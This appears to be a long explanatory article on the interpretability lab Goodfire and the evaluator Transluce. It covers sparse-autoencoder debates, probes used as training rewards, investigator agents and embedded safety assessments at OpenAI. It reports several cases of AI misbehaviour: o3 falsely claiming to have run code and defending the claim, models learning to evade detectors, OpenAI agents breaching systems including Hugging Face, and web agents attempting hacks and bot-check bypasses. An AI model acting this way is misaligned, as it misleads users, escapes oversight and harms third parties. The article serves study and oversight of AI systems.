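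The jump from 51% to 96% compares an untrained prompt with a trained probe, so it is weaker evidence for reading a model's internal workings than it looks. DeBERTa, which was also trained, did at least as well without an SAE or access to Llama's activations. Goodfire accepts that a trained model like this is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company already running Llama alongside its main model can add more probes at almost no cost, without disturbing the existing ones.

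The comparison with activation probes is more interesting because the SAE helped even though both kinds of probe start from the same activations. Goodfire had not expected this, since SAEs had not helped in most earlier tests.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran one of those tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They looked for situations in which SAEs should have an advantage, such as finding misleading correlations or poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. The group explains in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

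Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike those in training. Probes on SAE features did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the raw activations. Partly because of this result, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

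The team reasoned that if SAEs split a model's activity into clear concepts, their features should work better on unfamiliar data. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disagreed, because he expected that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment is evidence about classifiers, but weak evidence about whether the features are the right ones.

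In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested that more directly. They created artificial data from known features, as Conjecture had done in 2022, and found that an SAE recovered only 9% of the features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, but this result does not depend on probes, so Marks's objection does not apply.

The Rakuten result is therefore an exception. Goodfire suggested that the difference between artificial and real messages may be larger than the differences in earlier studies. Its SAE also had only eight times as many features as the layer had dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, and a larger set may split one useful concept into many narrow ones. Language may also explain the result, because the SAE probe did better in Japanese and in the mixture of languages but not in English alone,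 and the earlier studies had used only English.

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published in July 2025, Eric Ho argued that researchers should persist with interpretability. They can read every weight and activation in a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with a living cell. He guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, so the field had hardly been tried at scale. As an example of why it was needed, he cited a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before its release that something felt wrong, but they had no tool for finding the cause.

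These are good reasons to study models' internal workings, but they do not address the negative results on SAEs. Ho presented SAEs as one method among several, and by March 2026 Balsam and McGrath were describing a move away from SAEs in *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Goodfire was studying the geometry of activations, meaning curves and surfaces like the one in Evo 2. A list of separate features captures these shapes badly.

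Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead choose measurable tasks connected to a safety goal and use whatever method worked. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Goodfire also wanted measurable results, but it still aimed for a full understanding of models.

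### Using interpretability during training

In February 2026, McGrath proposed a new practical test in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He argued that developers should use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example, which he calls intentional design. He gives the example of training a model on many texts in which it does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on these texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

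Training works by calculating a gradient, which shows how small changes would affect the loss, the measure of the model's error. Goodfire breaks the gradient down by SAE feature. If a feature has strength f and direction d on a token, and g is the gradient with respect to the activations, its score is:

score = average over tokens of f × (d · g)

The SAE feature from the earlier examples has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. If the gradient on a token is (−1, −2), the feature's score for that token is 5 × (−0.6 − 1.6) = −11. A negative score means strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it. Sorting features by score gives a readable list of what the model would learn from the text. In McGrath's example, the list included pirate speech and arithmetic, but also encouraging language and sentences beginning with "So".

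A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. The obvious method, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient, fails because the model learns another way to represent the style. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem and can already handle fairly simple behaviours, but he does not fully describe any of them.

The main experiment was about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire trained a probe to detect them and used its output as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. Hallucinations fell by half. This result is useful, but it does not test the method in the pirate example, which involves selecting parts of a gradient. In this experiment, the probe only scored the model's answers.

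A well-known objection to training against a detector is that the model may learn to hide the signs the detector looks for while continuing to behave badly, leaving developers without a working detector. McGrath agreed that simple versions of the method have this problem. Goodfire addressed it by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training does not change. The trained model cannot evade the probe by rearranging its own activations, because the probe reads only the copy's. According to Goodfire, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

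The frozen copy prevents one problem, but the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy does not recognise as false. This becomes more likely as the trained model grows more capable than the copy. Goodfire's result shows that this problem did not spoil the experiment. But hallucination is a relatively easy case because people can check the answers independently, and deception would be harder.

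Another worry is that developers may want interpretability as a final check on a finished model, and a check is less convincing if training has already used it. McGrath suggested using methods that need little compute, such as SAEs, in training and saving slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, for the final test. He called this solution hypothetical and acknowledged that one trick could defeat all the methods if they share an assumption about how models represent concepts, such as superposition.

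### The return to neurons

In 2026, Transluce became the first to challenge that shared assumption. Its 2024 work had left open whether neurons or SAE features were the better unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on circuits, the sets of internal units and links that produce a particular behaviour. If superposition spreads each concept over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons should be much larger than one made of features.

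Their main task was grammar. Given "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They measured the preference m as the difference between the scores of the two verbs. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

If the whole model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points above, and a model with every unit averaged out scores the two equally, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, averaging out only the circuit and checking that the gap disappeared.

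About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, which matches the number of SAE features needed. This counts a neuron separately at each position in a sentence. Earlier studies had found that neurons did far worse, and Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices. The first was to measure an MLP layer's output, after another set of weights had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was how to estimate each neuron's influence, and a better method closed the remaining gap.

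Goodfire then challenged the idea behind its first product. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the original evidence for superposition. The cat-and-car neuron comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. He retrained the model with a modernized architecture but the same size and data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

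Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and added related ones. A neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. He warned that the figure depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job.

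The essay drew interest and criticism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. Some researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall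 outlook much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire gave more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model. Each time the model processed text, they removed the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's performance depends mostly on strong activations, which partly answers Choi and colleagues' worry about what neurons do at lower activity. It does not mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because different neurons are strongly active on different text.

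The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Using a description alone, a model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind would.

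These tests show that a description can predict when a neuron fires and how strongly. Explaining what the model computes also requires knowing how later neurons use the signal. Suppose a model must name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A neuron described as "active on cities in Texas" could belong to a model that works out the state first or to one that has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Arora and colleagues studied a task of this kind and found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state. Steering those groups changed the model's answer.

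Tigges and colleagues also traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, and they found that most neurons have a single dominant role. But knowing each neuron's role does not explain how billions of weights work together, which is the subject of Hilton's objection. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

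## 2025–2026: Transluce turns to testing behaviour, and both groups enter OpenAI

Transluce helped revive research on neurons, but by 2026 most of its reports were about how models behave. Researchers can study behaviour even when a model's weights are secret, which partly answers an objection that a reader of the 2024 founding letter raised.

*Research*, Transluce's dated index of its output, shows a shift towards testing behaviour. Two of the three research reports from October 2024 concerned neurons. For 2025, the index lists three evaluations of behaviour and four reports on training models to examine other models, the category in which Transluce files its work on internals. In 2026, up to early November, 11 of the 16 entries were evaluations or investigations of incidents involving AI agents. Transluce also continued to study internals, publishing work in August 2026 on activation oracles,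 which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### Investigator agents and the propensity bound

Rare behaviour is hard to find by ordinary testing. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million, a tester who tries 5,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. Since its launch, Transluce has worked on this problem by training investigator agents. These are models that search for inputs that make another model behave in a specified way.

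The investigator receives a description of the behaviour and writes a prompt. The target model replies, and a judge, usually another language model, grades whether the reply fits the description. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those that succeeded.

A success proves that the behaviour is possible, but the prompt may be one that no real user would ever write. In June 2025 Transluce's *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* addressed this with the propensity bound, a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs. Write p(x) for the probability that an ordinary user writes prompt x, π(x) for the probability that the investigator writes it, and q(x) for the probability that the reply shows the behaviour. The overall rate P is the sum of p(x)q(x) over all prompts. In the simplest case, where the judge marks each reply yes or no:

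log P ≥ average over the investigator's prompts of [log q(x) − log(π(x) / p(x))]

The first term is higher for prompts that work, and the second penalizes prompts that the investigator uses much more often than ordinary users do. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. An investigator trained to raise the right-hand side has to find prompts that are both effective and natural.

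Suppose an investigator uses two prompts equally often, and ordinary users write each one once in a million conversations. The first produces the behaviour 80% of the time and the second 20%. Averaging the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the logarithm of 0.4. The penalty is the logarithm of 500,000 (0.5 / 0.000001). The bound is therefore 0.4 / 500,000, or 0.8 in a million. The two prompts together contribute 1 in a million to the overall rate, so the bound is correct but slightly low.

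A low bound does not show that a model is safe, because the investigator may have missed the prompts that matter. The result also depends on p, which nobody knows exactly, so a language model stands in for the population of real users. If it overestimates how common odd prompts are, the calculated figure may be higher than the true rate. Mistakes by the judge distort q in the same way.

### Actions that o3 had not taken

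In April 2025 Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long private text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Transluce found that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not, and defended these claims when users questioned them.

Many of the cases involved computer code. The version of o3 that Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but it told users it had run Python programs to get its answers. In one conversation, it gave the user a number and claimed to have generated it and checked that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on its own laptop.

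Transluce's researchers first noticed the behaviour in their own conversations with o3. They then had an AI investigator hold many more, and used automated analysis to find the transcripts in which the model claimed to have used a tool. They also found that false claims about running code were more common in OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o3 than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because the investigator was probing for this behaviour, the counts are useful for comparing models but do not show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

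Transluce suggested several causes. Some apply to any language model, such as a tendency to agree with a user who assumes that the model can run code. Others are specific to reasoning models. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it cannot do something. OpenAI also removed the chain of thought from earlier turns of the conversation, so when a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning and could either admit this or make up an explanation.

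The second explanation is plausible because it would account for the elaborate excuses as well as the first false claim. But Transluce could not test the explanations properly, because that would require training versions of the model differently or examining the training records, which only OpenAI could do.

### Docent: searching the records of agents' work

An AI agent working on a long task leaves a record, or trace, of every command and result, and a single evaluation can produce more traces than anyone will read. Docent, Transluce's tool for searching them, finds patterns across many runs. Unlike Monitor, which let users explore what happened inside a model during one reply, Docent needs no access to activations.

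Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out complex tasks by typing commands into a computer. On the official leaderboard, the newer model scored 36.9% and the older one 43.4%. When Transluce ran the test again, the newer model trailed by 11.4 percentage points.

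The analysis had three steps:

1. **Compare runs.** For each task that one model failed and the other completed, a language model read both traces and wrote a short explanation of the failure. There were more than 100 such pairs.
2. **Look for patterns.** Docent combined the explanations to find differences that recurred across tasks. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during slow processes, such as installing large packages or training a model.
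3. **Count.** Transluce checked the pattern against the recorded data. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%.

The third step matters because the explanations in the first step come from a language model, which can misread a trace and still explain it convincingly. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points. The instructions did not mention a time limit, so the models could not plan for one. After less than an hour of work, Transluce concluded that the limit had probably caused the lower score.

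This is likely but not certain. The newer model timed out 20 points more often, so more than half of those extra timeouts would have had to become successes to close the 11.4-point gap. Leaving out every task with a timeout may also have removed the tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex was worst at. A direct test would give both models more time, or tell them about the limit. Even so, the leaderboard alone would have suggested that the newer model was less capable, and Docent gave a good reason to doubt that.

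### Evaluating models for the public

By 2026 Transluce was also helping to set rules for evaluators. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent testing of AI. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, among other things.

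Transluce also began investigating what AI agents were doing on the public internet. In September 2026 it reported early hacking attempts by agents, which it had found on urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. A week later it reported aggressive attempts by agents to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. In October, a volunteer writing on Transluce's site described two cases in which agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. They were apparently trying to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions. One agent had split its code across 42 web addresses.

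The volunteer in the Garner case could not identify the model or its operator. Traces on public websites can show that an agent did something unusual, but the records that would explain why usually belong to its operator. Another October post named models, including Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3, that had tried to get past bot checks during benchmark runs, but it did not establish that any had succeeded.

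### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce's founders wanted evaluators to be independent of AI companies. The lab received no money from AI developers themselves, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

The policy rules out funding that would let a donor control what Transluce publishes or forbid it to study a subject. Transluce does not own shares in AI developers. Staff and board members who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in one, cannot take part in evaluating that developer's models. The policy allows developers to pay for evaluations if Transluce discloses the payment, but the lab had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026.

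These rules deal better with direct payments and staff shareholdings than with dependence on a group of donors. Transluce could lose almost a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving, whatever its rules on editorial control. This dependence could make Transluce lenient towards Anthropic. It could also bias its evaluations of OpenAI, since a large part of its money comes from people whose wealth may depend on OpenAI's main rival. Transluce promises to disclose such funding alongside its results. But it does not count donors who had already left a developer as developer employees, so their donations are not included in the 38%.

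The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes a broader criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which traces links between AI companies, the evaluators in the forum and charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up the groups calling themselves independent evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is a board member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. He asks how people would feel if a similar chain connected oil companies to environmental inspectors.

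Bak-Coleman does not show that any donor changed a finding, and a shared adviser is weak evidence of influence. But his argument does not require proof of bias, because he uses a test from METR's own policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the connections would trust the assessment less. Some outsiders probably would trust Transluce's assessments less. The lab's disclosures let readers apply the test, though they don't settle the result. Transluce also has few obvious alternative sources of funding. Money from developers would be worse, and people who care enough about AI safety to pay for it often work in AI.

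### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

In November 2026, Goodfire and Transluce both agreed to work inside OpenAI, which made questions about their independence more pressing. That summer, OpenAI's staff had been trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during this period, and OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

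That was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. A sale would have given Anthropic's main competitor control of a company Anthropic had funded, and would probably have ended Goodfire's work for other AI developers.

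The price is evidence that OpenAI considered interpretability important, but not that Goodfire's methods could have explained the breaches. OpenAI may have wanted the researchers as much as the technology.

### Two assignments inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An embedded assessment is an examination by outside researchers who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Altman had promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

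OpenAI presented all four organisations as assessors, but Goodfire and Transluce have very different jobs.

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation |
| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| Publication | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | A final report, subject to redactions and limited to released models |

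Goodfire will use its own platform to examine the models, and OpenAI's researchers will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, although he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Contract work fits Goodfire's original plan to help developers debug their models, but it fits less well with the word "independent", particularly if the two companies have recently discussed a sale.

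Transluce's assignment is closer to an audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought. They can also examine a selection of OpenAI's tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce had none of these training records for its o3 study.

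OpenAI is not paying Transluce, but it is providing computing power, equipment and office space. It also has a good deal of control:

- OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.
- Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

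Transluce otherwise has editorial control, and it can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. An unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives fail to resolve.

The last restriction on the list may be the most important. OpenAI wrote that the first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use, and its security breaches in the summer showed why testing at those stages matters. Yet if Transluce finds a serious problem in a model that OpenAI never releases, the public will not learn about it, although the committee will.

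### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, and he thought all four organisations were good choices. But he objected that it did not provide the access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled a different set of voluntary commitments, made under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a retreat from the stronger promise.

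The terms support him. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to its employees. She argues that these conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

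Neither Goodfire nor Transluce appears to have published any findings from inside OpenAI by 5 December 2026. This is expected for Transluce, whose six weeks will run into January.

Apollo's assessment had already led to a public dispute by then. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access and objected to Apollo making it public while talks continued. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI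 Safety Pilot* (2026).

A similar disagreement could arise over Transluce's work, since OpenAI also decides how much more Transluce's team can see. Transluce has committed to publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.
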